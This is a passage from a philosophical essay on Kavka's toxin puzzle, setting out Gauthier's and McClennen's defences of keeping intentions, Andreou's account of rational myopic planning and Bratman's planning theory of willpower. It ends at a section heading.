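Gauthier denies that A is simply unlucky in the way a weak man is when a job requires strength. Strength limits what a person can do, whereas rationality concerns how they choose among the things they can do. If A's reasons come from his aim and he acts on them successfully, it is troubling that he should expect to do worse by that aim than he could have done.

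### Judging ways of deliberating

Gauthier's solution is to assess ways of deliberating before assessing acts. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads the agent to perform and those it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. An act is rational if the best way of deliberating supports it, even when another act would now serve the agent better. Philosophers call this a two-tier argument.

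Gauthier had defended a similar idea, constrained maximisation, in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. As McClennen summarises it in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, Gauthier held that under certain conditions it is rational to be disposed to keep to a fair cooperative scheme instead of choosing whatever maximises one's own utility. The 1994 argument adds a test for when to keep a particular commitment. Thoma reduces it to two questions that the agent asks when the time comes to act:

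- How well would I have done if I had never made any assurance?
- How well will I do if I act on the assurance?

If acting on the assurance leaves the agent at least as well off as never having made one, the agent should act on it. Otherwise the agent may do whatever is now best. Without an assurance, farmer A would have harvested alone, which is his third-best outcome, but if he keeps his word he gets his second-best, so he should help B. B can work this out too, so B helps first.

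The test leaves out what A would like most, which is to accept B's help and then break his word. Gauthier's reason is that A can't choose this as a plan. A can give a sincere assurance and later break it, but he can't sincerely give it while intending to break it.

Gauthier settled on comparing keeping an assurance with never having made it after rejecting two simpler rules. Under the first, an agent keeps every sincere assurance. But suppose I promise to meet you whatever happens, forgetting that I need the time to prepare for an important interview. If my absence would barely inconvenience you, it would be foolish to turn up. Under the second rule, an agent keeps only those assurances that it was rational to give. But suppose I offer you $100 for something you would have sold for $50. My offer was a mistake, so under this rule I could take the object and refuse to pay. If you knew that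 I thought this way, you would not sell to me. Under Gauthier's test, I skip the meeting, because keeping the promise would leave me worse off than never having made it. I pay the $100, provided the object is worth that much to me, because I am no worse off than if I had made no offer.

### Drinking after the money is banked

If the person offered the toxin forms the intention to drink it and then does, she gets a million dollars and a day of illness. She prefers this to having neither, which is what she would have had if she had never formed the intention. By Gauthier's test, then, she should drink. Because she knows tonight that she will have sufficient reason to drink tomorrow, she can form the intention and win the money.

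Many philosophers find this conclusion absurd. When she picks up the vial, the money is already hers, and drinking can only make her ill. In reply, Gauthier supposes that she could have herself strapped to a couch before midnight, with a tube running from the vial to her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, the money would be worth an uncomfortable night and a day's illness. Deciding to drink would get her the same money without the uncomfortable night, so Gauthier concludes that this must be rational too.

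His opponents can agree with all of this. Strapping herself down and making up her mind both happen before midnight and help her win the money, while drinking does nothing to help her win it. The person on the couch has no choice to make in the morning, so her case doesn't settle what someone who still has a choice should do. Gauthier's point that nobody can plan to form the intention and then abandon it has the same gap. It explains why she can't set out to get the money without the illness, but it doesn't show that she should drink if she finds herself with the money in the bank and the vial still full.

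Gauthier's opponents agree that the agent would do well to decide to drink the toxin, but they think drinking it is irrational. His main complaint is that she would then have to outwit her own rationality to get the money. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Even philosophers who want plans to carry weight disagree with him about this, including Michael Bratman, who ties a plan's authority partly to whether the agent would regret abandoning it.

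### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

A person can have good reason to become someone who acts irrationally. Derek Parfit's 1984 example, "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", is the standard case. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens his safe. The man has called the police, who are about fifteen minutes away. He realises that even if he opens the safe, the robber will probably kill the whole family to stop them from describing the getaway car. So he takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational. He reels about the room and says, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's only sensible course is to leave before the police arrive.

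Taking the drug was rational, but what the man said and did under its influence was not, which makes this a case of rationally induced irrationality. Gauthier's opponents can describe the toxin case in the same way. It would be rational for the agent to convince herself that drinking is rational, if she could, but her belief would be false.

Gauthier answers that this description is unnecessary. He accepts that a belief can be useful and false, because truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how anyone reached them. He denies that acts have a comparable independent standard. On his view, an act's rationality depends on its relation to good deliberation, and deliberation is good to the extent that it serves the agent's aim. If someone can deliberate in a way that leads her to drink the toxin, and does better by deliberating that way, he sees no reason to call her deliberation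 irrational.

Levy argues that a rational course of action can contain an irrational act. Gauthier judges the whole course, intending to drink and then drinking, by comparing its outcome with that of not intending to drink. By the same method, we should judge drinking by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, and drinking has the worse one. Gauthier would need a separate argument that every act in a rational course is rational, and Levy finds none in his work. Believing this claim would be profitable, but Gauthier himself allows that profitable beliefs can be false. I think Levy is right that the burden of proof is on Gauthier. But Levy's method leaves farmer A harvesting alone, which is the result that led Gauthier to look for an alternative.

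Some useful dispositions can get people killed. In Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), you and I are on a desert island and can each tell how the other is disposed to act. You are disposed to carry out your threats, and you plan to make me your slave by repeatedly threatening to explode a bomb. My only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. I do, but then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If acting on a disposition is rational whenever acquiring it was, I should refuse, even though you will then kill us both.

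Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view. The test in *Assure and Threaten* avoids that conclusion because the agent applies the test at the time of acting. Refusing the coconut would leave the agent far worse off than if they had never learned to ignore threats, so they should hand it over.

### Threats and the price of the revision

This revision conflicted with Gauthier's earlier defence of the rationality of deterrence. In another of his farming examples, two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane. One wants to stop contributing, and the other threatens to let the whole lane fall into disrepair if he does. If the threat fails and she carries it out, she is left without a usable lane. She would have done better to make no threat and maintain the lane alone. Under Gauthier's test, she shouldn't carry out the threat, and because she knows this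 in advance, she can't sincerely make it.

The test can also prevent an agent from making assurances that are worth the risk. In one example, Gauthier gets 5 if he and his neighbour don't exchange help. If they do, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting nothing, for a higher expected value of 6.4. But if he is unlucky, helping will leave him worse off than if he had made no assurance, and under the test he needn't help. His neighbour can foresee this. She would get 9 without an exchange, 10 if he returned her help and 0 if he didn't. If he helps only when he is lucky, her expected value is 8, so she refuses, and he gets 5.

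Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to policies. Someone who regularly makes assurances of this kind may gain overall, even though a few leave them worse off. They can then compare keeping an unlucky assurance with never having adopted the policy. The same reasoning allows some threats, such as a firm's policy of retaliating when competitors cut their prices. It doesn't allow what he calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring disaster on the person carrying it out. If such a threat fails, however unlikely that is, the loss will outweigh everything gained from the policy.

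Gauthier therefore concedes that a rational agent will sometimes be unable to form an intention it would benefit from having. This is close to the fault he found in the standard view. He could have avoided it by holding that an agent should carry out any plan that was worth adopting, but then the agent would have to carry out apocalyptic threats knowing that the plan had failed. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's life will go best as judged from every point in time.

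Gauthier's opponents might ask why the agent may reconsider after a failed threat but not after a successful intention. He answers that a failed threat shows that the plan has gone wrong, whereas receiving the million dollars shows that it is working as she hoped.

### Time slices and the dead hand of the past

The farmers and the person with the toxin have constant preferences, so it makes sense to ask which way of deliberating serves those preferences best. The question is harder to ask about the television viewer, whose ranking changes, and Thoma later made this difficulty central to her objection to two-tier arguments. Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice takes the change into account. He divides the agent into time slices, each of which is the agent at one moment, with the beliefs and preferences it has then. As Thoma explains his view, resolute choice is justified when it leaves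 some time slices better off than sophisticated choice would and none worse off. Economists call this a Pareto improvement when it involves different people. McClennen applies the idea within one person's life and calls it intrapersonal optimality.

The television viewer always prefers one episode to none. She watches one if she is a resolute chooser but none if she is a sophisticated chooser, so being resolute leaves every time slice of her better off.

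The condition is fairly demanding. Suppose that stopping after the first episode would frustrate the viewer so much that she would then rather have watched nothing. Watching one episode would leave that time slice worse off than sophisticated choice would, and McClennen's argument would no longer apply. The argument also depends on comparing resolute choice with sophisticated choice, because resolute choice would leave the tempted time slice worse off than naive choice would.

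McClennen agrees with Gauthier that the rational agent drinks the toxin. Both tonight and tomorrow afternoon, she would rather have the money and a day's illness than neither.

When tomorrow afternoon comes, though, it is hard to see why she should care what she intended the night before. Philosophers sometimes say that a person who acts on past preferences or plans that no longer serve her is in the grip of the "dead hand of the past".

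As Piper reports in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has its own incentive to keep the earlier self's resolution, because it too gains when resolute choice is the best arrangement for the selves taken together. The earlier deliberation also produces a rule that guides later choices and shapes the agent's preferences.

I doubt that this is enough. The later self gains from the earlier self's having expected her to cooperate, but by the time she has to act, she keeps that gain whether or not she drinks. If the rule changes her preferences so that she now prefers to drink, then drinking is ordinary maximisation and needs no special defence. Drinking is harder to defend if she still prefers not to.

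Gauthier's agent may change her mind if her values change or if the situation is not what she expected. Even when nothing has changed, she asks whether, given what she now knows, keeping to her intention leaves her better off than never having formed it. Her reason for drinking still comes from her reason for having formed the intention, and Gauthier thinks this is the right order when an intention has benefits of its own. Levy replies that the reason to honour the intention and the reason to avoid pain both come from the same concern for her own interests. By that measure, not drinking is better, since she loses nothing by it and avoids a day's illness.

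Gauthier extended his account to temptation in 1996, but a year later he was less sure. He had come to think that cooperating with others is rational partly because we regard them as ends in themselves, and that we don't regard our earlier selves that way. His new proposal relied on preferences that survive the temptation. Even while the viewer wants a second episode today, she may prefer to watch only one tomorrow. Gauthier called these "vanishing point" preferences and thought she should act on them today as well.

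### Judging a method of choice by its success

Gauthier and McClennen both argue that their way of choosing is rational because people who use it do better. In *Justifying Rational Choice*, Verbeek questions whether success can show that a way of choosing is rational. He discusses the philosopher David Velleman's objection that this reasoning is circular. If we choose a method of choice by asking which one gives the best results, we are already using a method of choice, and its rationality is part of what we are trying to establish.

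Verbeek doesn't find this decisive, because a pragmatist will say that success is the right standard for methods too. He thinks the toxin case shows the problem more clearly. Resolute choice pays there because the billionaire rewards people for being resolute, which is no evidence that they choose well. Under Stalin, a person might have been safer believing everything the Communist Party claimed, but we wouldn't conclude that the claims were well supported.

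Gauthier thinks a person can see that a belief would make their life go better and still regard it as unsupported. He thinks action is different, because someone who sees, at the moment of acting, that an act would make their life go better can't regard it as unsupported by a method that aims at success. Verbeek replies that Gauthier makes the wrong comparison. Methods of choice aim at a good life, but methods of forming beliefs aim at truth, so Gauthier should ask whether someone could see that ignoring the evidence would give them more true beliefs. They couldn't, because anything that showed them this would itself be evidence.

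If the comparison holds, a good method of choice can lead to failure without being faulty, just as a good method of inquiry can lead to a false belief. Success is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to be rational. Verbeek still holds that people shouldn't perform an act once they realise it will lead to failure, as they should give up a belief once they realise it is false. This seems to count against drinking the toxin, since the drinker knows she would be better off not drinking it.

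Sometimes it isn't even clear what success would be. Verbeek gives an example of an agent who must choose between lotteries without knowing how likely each event is. With the lotteries relabelled, the payoffs are:

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| Y | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| Z | $0 | $10 | $4 |

The agent wants to keep its largest possible regret as small as it can. Its regret in each event is the difference between what it gets and the most it could have got from the other lotteries on offer. When X, Y and Z are all available, its largest possible regret is $8 for X, $9 for Y and $10 for Z, so X is best. But when only X and Z are available, its largest possible regret is $8 for X and $6 for Z, so Z is better.

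Now suppose the agent can take Y at once or wait and choose between X and Z. A naive agent waits for X but ends up with Z. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes Y, and a resolute agent waits and takes X. In a choice between two lotteries at a time, the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so whichever lottery it ends up with, it prefers another. The resolute agent seems to have done best because X came first when all three were available, but we can't recommend resolute choice for reaching the best outcome if there isn't one. Verbeek concludes that any of the three methods can be acceptable, even the naive one, depending on the situation and the basis for the agent's preferences.

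## Andreou's case for rational myopic planning, 2004

Gauthier and his opponents disagree about whether drinking the toxin is rational, but both assume that if it is irrational, a rational agent will see tonight that she won't drink it tomorrow, and so can't form the intention. Andreou questions this assumption in *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*. A rational agent might never ask herself what she will do tomorrow afternoon. She could then intend to drink, and collect the money, even if drinking would be irrational.

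Andreou argues against the general view that instrumental rationality rules out myopic planning whenever there is time to deliberate. The people in her examples have all evening to decide, so lack of time does not excuse their failure to look ahead.

The myopic planner doesn't ask whether she will carry out her intention, or whether her circumstances and motives will favour doing so. These questions can have different answers. Someone who plans to get up at six may have good reason to do so and still sleep until eight, while someone who drinks the toxin out of stubbornness carries out her plan for no good reason. A planner who considers neither question will make some plans that she obviously won't carry out, and others that it would be irrational to carry out.

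In outline, the argument is:

1. A person can form an intention without having judged whether she will act on it, or whether she should.
2. Instrumental rationality requires her to predict her own conduct only when her aims depend on the prediction.
3. In some cases, forming an intention serves her aims whether or not she acts on it, and she can see this without predicting what she will do.
4. So in those cases she can plan myopically without any failure of instrumental rationality.

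### Intending without expecting to act

Two influential accounts of intention would make myopic planning impossible, because both require a person who intends to do something to have made a judgement that the myopic planner does not make. On the account that Andreou associates with Robert Audi, the person must believe that they will probably do it. On Donald Davidson's account, they must judge that doing it would be desirable.

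Andreou borrows two examples from Bratman to argue against Audi's account. In each, a man intends to do something without believing that he will do it. The first intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows he is absent-minded and has no settled view about whether he will remember. The second intends to carry out a rescue, though he seriously doubts that he will manage its series of difficult steps.

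Andreou adapts a case from the philosopher Howard Sobel to argue against Davidson's account. You ask me to touch my nose, for no reason, and I don't bother. You then offer me $10 to form the intention to touch it when you raise your hand. You have a machine that will beep as soon as I have the intention, and I get the money whether or not I touch my nose. I form the intention, the machine beeps and you pay me, but I have never judged that touching my nose would be a good thing to do.

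This example is less useful against Kavka. He held that you can't intend what you have no reason to do, "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act". I have no substantial reason not to touch my nose, so Kavka could accept Andreou's description and still deny that anyone can intend to drink the toxin. Other philosophers reject the example outright. *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle* (Semerani, 2025) discusses the view that the benefits of having an intention are never real reasons for intending.

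More ordinary cases count against that view. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, describes someone who settles a choice now so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with an important task. She benefits from deciding, whichever option she picks. But she presumably also has some reason to carry out that option, so the example doesn't show that the benefits of having an intention are enough to justify it.

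In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) imagines Ted, who believes that an evil genius will make him drink any non-lethal toxin that comes near him, by disguising it as iced tea or sending him sleepwalking to the vial. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to. He wins the million although he is convinced that he will have no reason to drink. Mele therefore disagrees with Kavka about why the rest of us fail. He concludes that we can't intend to drink because we are convinced that we won't even try to, and nobody can intend what they are convinced they won't try to do.

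Andreou accepts a similar limit, which she calls the negative belief constraint. A person can't form the intention to do something if she is sure that she won't do it. Perhaps she also can't if she thinks that she probably won't, although Andreou finds this less compelling. The constraint is negative because it requires only that a belief be absent. The man who may forget the bookshop satisfies it, and so does a person who has never considered whether she will do what she intends. From this point on, Andreou assumes that myopic planning is coherent, though she doesn't offer these examples as a full defence of that claim.

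### The belief-economising agent

Andreou then describes a person who leaves such matters unconsidered and is still rational. This belief-economising agent predicts her own future choices when, and only when, instrumental rationality requires it. Otherwise she leaves the question open rather than making a convenient guess.

Suppose she is considering a bond fund that charges a stiff penalty for withdrawals within six months. Before she invests, she works out whether she is likely to need the money sooner. If she could withdraw at any time without penalty, she would invest without working this out, because the answer would make no difference.

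She doesn't need a theory of rationality to do this, because she can think about the fund and the penalty without asking what rationality requires of her. Andreou counts an agent as instrumentally rational if it has conscious goals and reasons well in pursuing them. In Andreou's view, also requiring the agent to think of itself as rational would over-intellectualise the idea.

### Intending to drink without looking ahead

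When the billionaire makes his offer, the belief-economising agent sees that the intention will bring her a million dollars and that the toxin will at worst make her ill for a day. She will be much better off whether she drinks or not. As with the fund that has no penalty, she doesn't need to predict what she will do, so she doesn't. She forms the intention, and the brain scanner detects it at midnight.

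This works only if the agent can see that forming the intention would benefit her without also seeing that she won't drink. Andreou argues that these two judgments depend on different facts. To see the benefit, the agent needs to know that the prize is large and the illness comparatively minor. To predict whether she will drink, she must consider and combine further facts about the situation and herself. For instance, she might have to notice that by the afternoon she will have nothing left to gain by drinking, and that she doesn't keep resolutions for their own sake.

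The two sets of facts are more closely related than Andreou suggests. To know that she will profit whether or not she drinks, the agent has to understand that the money doesn't depend on drinking. She also knows that the toxin will hurt. She could easily infer from this that she won't drink, but she might not, because people often fail to connect two things they know.

Andreou's argument makes room for a position that had been missing from the debate:

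| Position | Is drinking rational? | Can a rational agent form the intention? |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and McClennen | Yes | Yes |
| Their usual opponents | No | No |
| The neglected position | No | Yes, if she hasn't looked ahead |

Andreou does not herself argue that drinking is irrational. Levy later supported that half of the position by rejecting Gauthier's argument and another that treats the intention as a promise to oneself.

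The argument also does not depend on what happens the next day. The agent may drink out of inertia, in which case she gets the million and a stomach ache. If she stops to think first, she will leave the toxin alone and keep the money. Gauthier pointed out that nobody can plan to keep the money without drinking, but she had no such plan, since she intended to drink and then changed her mind.

### One programme before bed

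Andreou thinks that people often do this too, avoiding beliefs they don't need, though less consistently than her imaginary agent. A couple of nights a week, she intends to watch one television programme and then go to bed. If she doesn't have to get up early, she starts watching without working out whether she will really stop after one. She doesn't need to know, because she would rather stay up a bit late than watch nothing.

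Thoma's television viewer has almost the same plan as Andreou, but the viewer needs a forecast because she would rather watch nothing than two episodes. Andreou has that preference only when she has an early start, and she doesn't claim that she can skip the forecast on those nights.

Her other example is a vow. While waiting anxiously for a bus she might already have missed, she swore to leave more time before important appointments. She didn't predict whether she would keep the resolution, since she saw no harm in making it. But it could do some harm if broken resolutions make a person take later ones less seriously. A single vow at a bus stop would do very little, but someone who makes one every week might do well to check how the earlier ones turned out.

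In these everyday cases, a forecast would waste effort but wouldn't prevent anything. Andreou could predict that she will watch three programmes and still sit down just as happily, although she might then no longer intend to watch only one. These cases support her claim that rational people plan without looking ahead, but they don't show that anyone gains from failing to look ahead, as the agent in the toxin case does.

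Andreou's more recent paper "Micromanagement and Poor Self-Control" raises a related worry. According to *Managing temptation*, a published comment on the paper, she argues that some apparent failures of self-control come from managing oneself too closely. *Managing temptation* replies that diminished self-control must still be part of the explanation.

### What a forecast is worth

Andreou gives no rule for deciding when a forecast is required. The calculation in this part is an addition to her argument and does not come from her paper. A forecast of one's own conduct is worth making when

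p × G > c

where p is the chance that the forecast will change what one does now, G is the gain if it does, and c is the cost of making it.

Suppose the bond fund will earn the agent $150 more than her savings account if she leaves the money in for six months. If she withdraws it early, the penalty will leave her $400 worse off than if she had kept it in savings. From past experience, she thinks there is a 20% chance that she will need the money early. With no further thought she would invest, since her expected gain is 0.8 × $150 − 0.2 × $400, or $40.

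She could instead spend an evening going through her likely expenses. This would tell her for certain whether she will need the money, but it would take effort she values at $30. There is a 20% chance that the forecast would lead her to keep the money in the account and save $400, so it is worth $80 and she should make it. If the chance of needing the money were below 7.5%, the forecast would be worth less than $30, and she should invest without it, even if the penalty sounds large.

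| | Fund with penalty | Fund without penalty | Toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the forecast changes what she does now | 20% | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| Gain if it does | $400 | None | −$1,000,000 |
| Value of the forecast before its cost | $80 | $0 | Nearly −$1,000,000 |
| Cost of making it | $30 | $30 | A moment's thought |
| Worth making? | Yes | No | No |

Leaving aside what it takes to obtain, a forecast normally can't have negative value for someone with stable preferences, because she can always ignore it. In the toxin case she can't ignore it, because once she is sure that she won't drink, the negative belief constraint prevents her from forming the intention to drink. The forecast has negative value because it removes her ability to form that intention, even though it is accurate.

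The effort of thinking therefore plays a different part in the two kinds of case. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) separates idealised decision theory, which asks what agents with no processing limits should do, from theories that take such limits as given. Forecasting takes an idealised agent no effort, so it has no reason to limit its forecasting in the bond cases. If it automatically draws every conclusion that its evidence supports, it can't plan myopically, and it loses the million. Andreou's agent wins the million because there are things she hasn't thought about. Andreou's argument is about limited reasoners, but that is no objection to it, since all real agents are limited reasoners.

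A limited reasoner would also struggle to know that a forecast isn't worth making without first making it. In practice she would have to rely on rough cues, such as the word "penalty" in a contract. A habit of looking ahead when the sums are large and the terms unusual would serve her well in almost every other case. But it would also make her look ahead when a billionaire offered her a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin. Andreou avoids this problem by stipulating that her agent forecasts only when it is required. Real people with sensible habits would probably do worse in the toxin case than Andreou's agent does.

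### The fully informed agent

Kavka makes it hard for his agent not to look ahead. Her first thought after signing is that she can collect the million and avoid the toxin, so she has made the forecast before she tries to form the intention. She can't undo the forecast, because the contract rules out "forgetting the main relevant facts of the situation", a clause Andreou omits when quoting the terms.

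Mele gives an example of breaking that clause. Ted's brother Fred arranges for the toxin to be in his afternoon tea and for himself to have forgotten about it by then. At midnight he can intend to drink it, because he is confident that he will, but the contract disqualifies him. Andreou's agent still knows all the facts she was given but hasn't drawn a conclusion from them. The contract as Kavka wrote it doesn't forbid this, so its terms don't rule out Andreou's argument. But the argument doesn't help Kavka's protagonist, who has already drawn the conclusion.

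Mele considers a stricter contract, under which the agent must be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink. He uses this condition to isolate the question of whether anyone can intend an act while knowing that they will have no reason for it. Andreou's agent needs this conviction to qualify for the prize, but it will undermine her intention to drink if she notices that people don't usually make themselves ill for no reason. Mele thinks any normal agent who is "the least bit reflective" will notice this, and Andreou's rational agents are reflective by definition.

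Even without the stricter contract, the agent might be unable to avoid noticing that she will have no motive to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller argues that a person can't form an intention through deliberation if she believes that she will have no motive that could explain the act. In his view, Ted passes this test because his own intention, which he has no reason to give up, can serve as his motive. Like Andreou's requirement, this one is negative, so people don't have to look for motives to meet it. But Rudy-Hiller also thinks that anyone who forms intentions must be able to detect when a motive will be missing, and he assumes that any ordinary person offered the toxin would believe that she will have no motive to drink it.

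Andreou can accept that people have this ability and deny that they always exercise it. She points out that reading about a case in a philosophical work invites theoretical reflection, and that the description highlights features that a person living through it might not consider. This is a fair warning about intuitions, since readers of Kavka's article learn within two pages why they can't win. But someone actually offered a million dollars, with a lawyer in the family reading the contract, seems unlikely to think about it less than a philosophy student does.

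Andreou also concedes that some rational agents can't plan myopically in the toxin case. One such agent thinks of herself as instrumentally rational, knows the correct theory of instrumental rationality and keeps both facts in mind whenever she forms an intention. If the correct theory requires her always to do what best serves her aims, she will be sure that she won't drink the toxin, so she can't intend to. Andreou replies that a rational agent needn't be like this, which is enough for her conclusion that rationality and myopic planning can go together. It does mean that an agent could miss out on a million dollars because she has learned the correct theory and remembers it when she tries to form the intention.

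### Not looking on purpose

Someone who has read Andreou's paper might try to use it by deciding not to forecast whether she will drink, since she knows that a forecast could cost her the money. But if she decides this because a forecast would show that she won't drink, she has already made the forecast.

Andreou's agent has a more innocent reason for not forecasting, namely that the intention benefits her either way. This reason implies nothing about what the forecast would reveal. The negative value in the table explains why she is lucky not to forecast, but it can't be her reason, at least if she is certain of that value.

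A person who is unsure whether she will drink has some room to deliberately avoid thinking about it. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that careful thought would leave her certain that she won't drink, and a 40% chance that it would leave her certain that she will. Thinking about it would then cost her $600,000 in expectation. She can decide against it for that reason and still satisfy Andreou's constraint, because she isn't sure that she won't drink. But she already believes that she probably won't, and if the stronger version of the constraint is correct, that belief is enough to rule out avoiding the question.

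She loses that room as she gets to know herself better. After dropping a hundred pointless resolutions, she can't sincerely put the chance at 60%, and refusing to think about it won't change what she already believes.

In her entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in 2025, Andreou describes another kind of help that people can't plan to use. Someone might drift into a superstitious fear that taking the money and not drinking would jinx her. She would then be confident that she would drink and could easily form the intention. Superstition helps by giving her a poorly grounded belief. The myopic planner is less open to criticism because myopic planning gives her no such belief. The entry doesn't list the 2004 paper. Andreou writes there that anyone with a clear understanding of the toxin case will probably find the intention difficult, if not impossible, to form. This is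 consistent with the earlier argument if a clear understanding includes the forecast.

### A rational plan or a blameless planner

A critic might say Andreou has shown only that the myopic planner has an excuse for making a plan she should never have made. Similarly, a host who serves food that she couldn't have known was spoiled is blameless, but it would have been better if she hadn't served it.

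The comparison fails because forming the intention, which made the planner a millionaire, was the best thing she could have done. Andreou can reach this verdict without the kind of two-tier argument that Gauthier needs to defend drinking the toxin. Forming the intention and leaving tomorrow's question alone both help bring about the payment, but drinking does not.

It doesn't follow that her plan is good in the sense that she should carry it out. Mele asks separately whether it is rational for Ted to form the intention, to keep it the next day and to act on it. The answers differ for Andreou's agent. It is rational for her to form the intention at midnight, but by the afternoon she gains nothing from keeping it and, unlike Ted, can avoid the toxin by giving it up. If drinking is irrational, she ought to change her mind as soon as she considers the matter.

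Some philosophers will still object to the midnight intention. Beddor, in *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, takes one lesson of the puzzle to be that it is irrational to intend to do something you know will be irrational. Andreou's agent doesn't break this rule, since she doesn't know that drinking will be irrational. She would break a stricter rule against intending what a moment's thought would show to be irrational, and the dispute is over whether to accept that rule. Its defenders can say that people are answerable for conclusions they could easily draw. But in the toxin case, drawing the conclusion would serve none of the agent's aims, so Andreou has the stronger argument if the standard is instrumental rationality.

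Kavka thought that someone with good reason to intend an act but not to perform it must give up rational action, rational intention or some aspect of her own rationality, such as her correct belief that she needn't drink the toxin to win. Andreou's agent can keep all three. She lacks a further belief about her own conduct, but she had no need to form it.

### When the reward depends on the act

The billionaire pays for an intention and doesn't care whether anyone drinks the toxin, but people who reward intentions usually do care about the act. In Hume's example, farmer B will help A with his harvest only if he expects A to help him in return. A may sincerely intend to return the favour because he hasn't thought about what he will want once his own crop is in. But B can work that out, and if he concludes that A will stay at home, he won't help, however sincere A is.

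Not looking ahead is equally useless in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction. In a version by James Joyce that Greene quotes, a psychologist who is very good at predicting what people will do stops you on a Monday and offers you a thousand dollars. The previous Friday, he put a million dollars into your bank account if he predicted that you would refuse, and nothing if he predicted that you would accept. Accepting can't change what he did on Friday, so it leaves you a thousand dollars better off either way, but the people who refuse tend to be the ones who received the million.

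McClennen's resolute chooser would refuse the thousand if she had resolved to do so before Friday. But if she first hears of the offer on Monday, she had no chance to make that resolution, so she accepts and is probably not a millionaire.

Andreou took up this kind of difficulty in *The Newxin puzzle* (2008), after declining to take sides between Gauthier and McClennen and the traditional view in her 2004 defence of myopic planning. She argues that trying to bring rationality closer to practical success leads to a more radical revision than the debate had recognised. Greene takes from her paper the point that rules requiring an actual commitment sometimes do worse than rules that also allow for hypothetical ones. Anyone who rejects the traditional view because it makes rational people poorer would then have to let people be bound by resolutions they never made.

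## Plans, resolutions and regret: defending willpower, 1987 to 2023

The television viewer's intention to stop after one episode, unlike the intention to drink the toxin, is worth having only if she carries it out. Michael Bratman has tried to show that stopping can be rational even though by then she would rather keep watching. He starts from people's reasons for making plans at all, rather than from the profit offered for one unusual commitment.

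### Why plans resist revision

Bratman set out his planning theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that people settle some matters in advance and fill in the details as they go. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman 2017), he gives the example of a student who plans to earn a law degree. The plan gives her problems to solve, such as what to specialise in, and rules out options that don't fit it. She can switch from criminal law to tort law while still carrying out the larger plan.

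Because intentions guide people in this way, they have to meet standards that desires don't. Metapsychology's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's 2018 book of that name, explains that a person can rationally want two things that exclude each other but can't rationally intend to get both. Someone who intends an end, rather than merely dreaming of it, must also intend the means to it.

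Plans also need some stability, because people have limited time and attention and couldn't organise their lives or coordinate with others if they reconsidered every decision whenever it came to mind. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman emphasises that people often keep to an intention out of habit, without deliberating about it. He defends this with a two-tier argument, in which the habit is reasonable because of its results and keeping a particular intention is reasonable because it comes from that habit.

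He restricts this argument because of an objection the philosopher J. J. C. Smart had made to some utilitarians. Smart accused them of "rule worship" for following a generally useful rule even when they could see that breaking it would do more good. A similar objection applies to plans. The habit argument covers a viewer who switches off without a second thought, but not one who stops to think and finds she would rather watch another episode.

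### The second glass of wine

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman imagines someone who enjoys wine with dinner and also wants to work afterwards. One glass is pleasant, but a second spoils the evening's work. Considering her dinners as a whole, she ranks one glass above two. But during dinner she values a second glass more highly "just this once", while still preferring the overall pattern of one glass. Bratman asks whether she can rationally adopt a one-glass policy and then keep to it when tempted.

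At the moment of choice, her policy favours refusing, but her evaluation of this particular glass favours drinking. She holds both attitudes now, so a defence of refusing doesn't have to give authority to a preference she has lost. Bratman asks why her present evaluation should take priority, as it does in the standard picture.

Bratman's answer is that evaluations normally show where a person stands. On his account, to value something is to have a policy of treating it as a reason when deliberating. Such policies connect a person's thoughts and actions over long periods. Philosophers in the tradition of John Locke think that psychological connections of this general kind make someone the same person over time. Bratman argues that attitudes that help create these connections have "agential authority", meaning that they determine what counts as the agent's own point of view.

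The diner's judgement in favour of a second glass affects only her reasoning this evening, whereas her policy guides her choices at every dinner. There is therefore more reason to treat the policy as representing her, and refusing the glass can be instrumentally rational on balance.

This argument relies on the contrast between a general policy and a single occasion. But the television viewer may have resolved only to watch one episode this afternoon, and a resolution that lasts an hour does little to organise a life. The argument also favours bad policies. A man who has avoided doctors all his life might become frightened one evening and judge that he should see one just this once. If authority comes from organising a life, his policy has more of it than his judgment that evening. Bratman himself later concluded that the argument covered too few cases of willpower.

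His other argument is that the usefulness of stable plans supports a presumption in favour of keeping to a policy, even for someone who has reconsidered it, provided she doesn't distrust the way she arrived at it. The presumption puts the burden of proof on the case for change, but it isn't an extra reason to refuse the wine. If deciding to do something created a reason to do it, people could make a pointless act reasonable just by deciding on it, which philosophers call bootstrapping.

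A clear preference for something else is normally enough to overcome the presumption in favour of a policy. Sticking to the policy anyway would be "policy worship", Bratman's counterpart to Smart's rule worship. But the diner also knows that she will regret a second glass and be glad if she refuses it. Bratman argues that people who plan normally identify with how they will see matters later. Because she expects to regret the glass, her present evaluation can lack its usual authority, and the presumption then stands.

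### Separating the wine from the toxin

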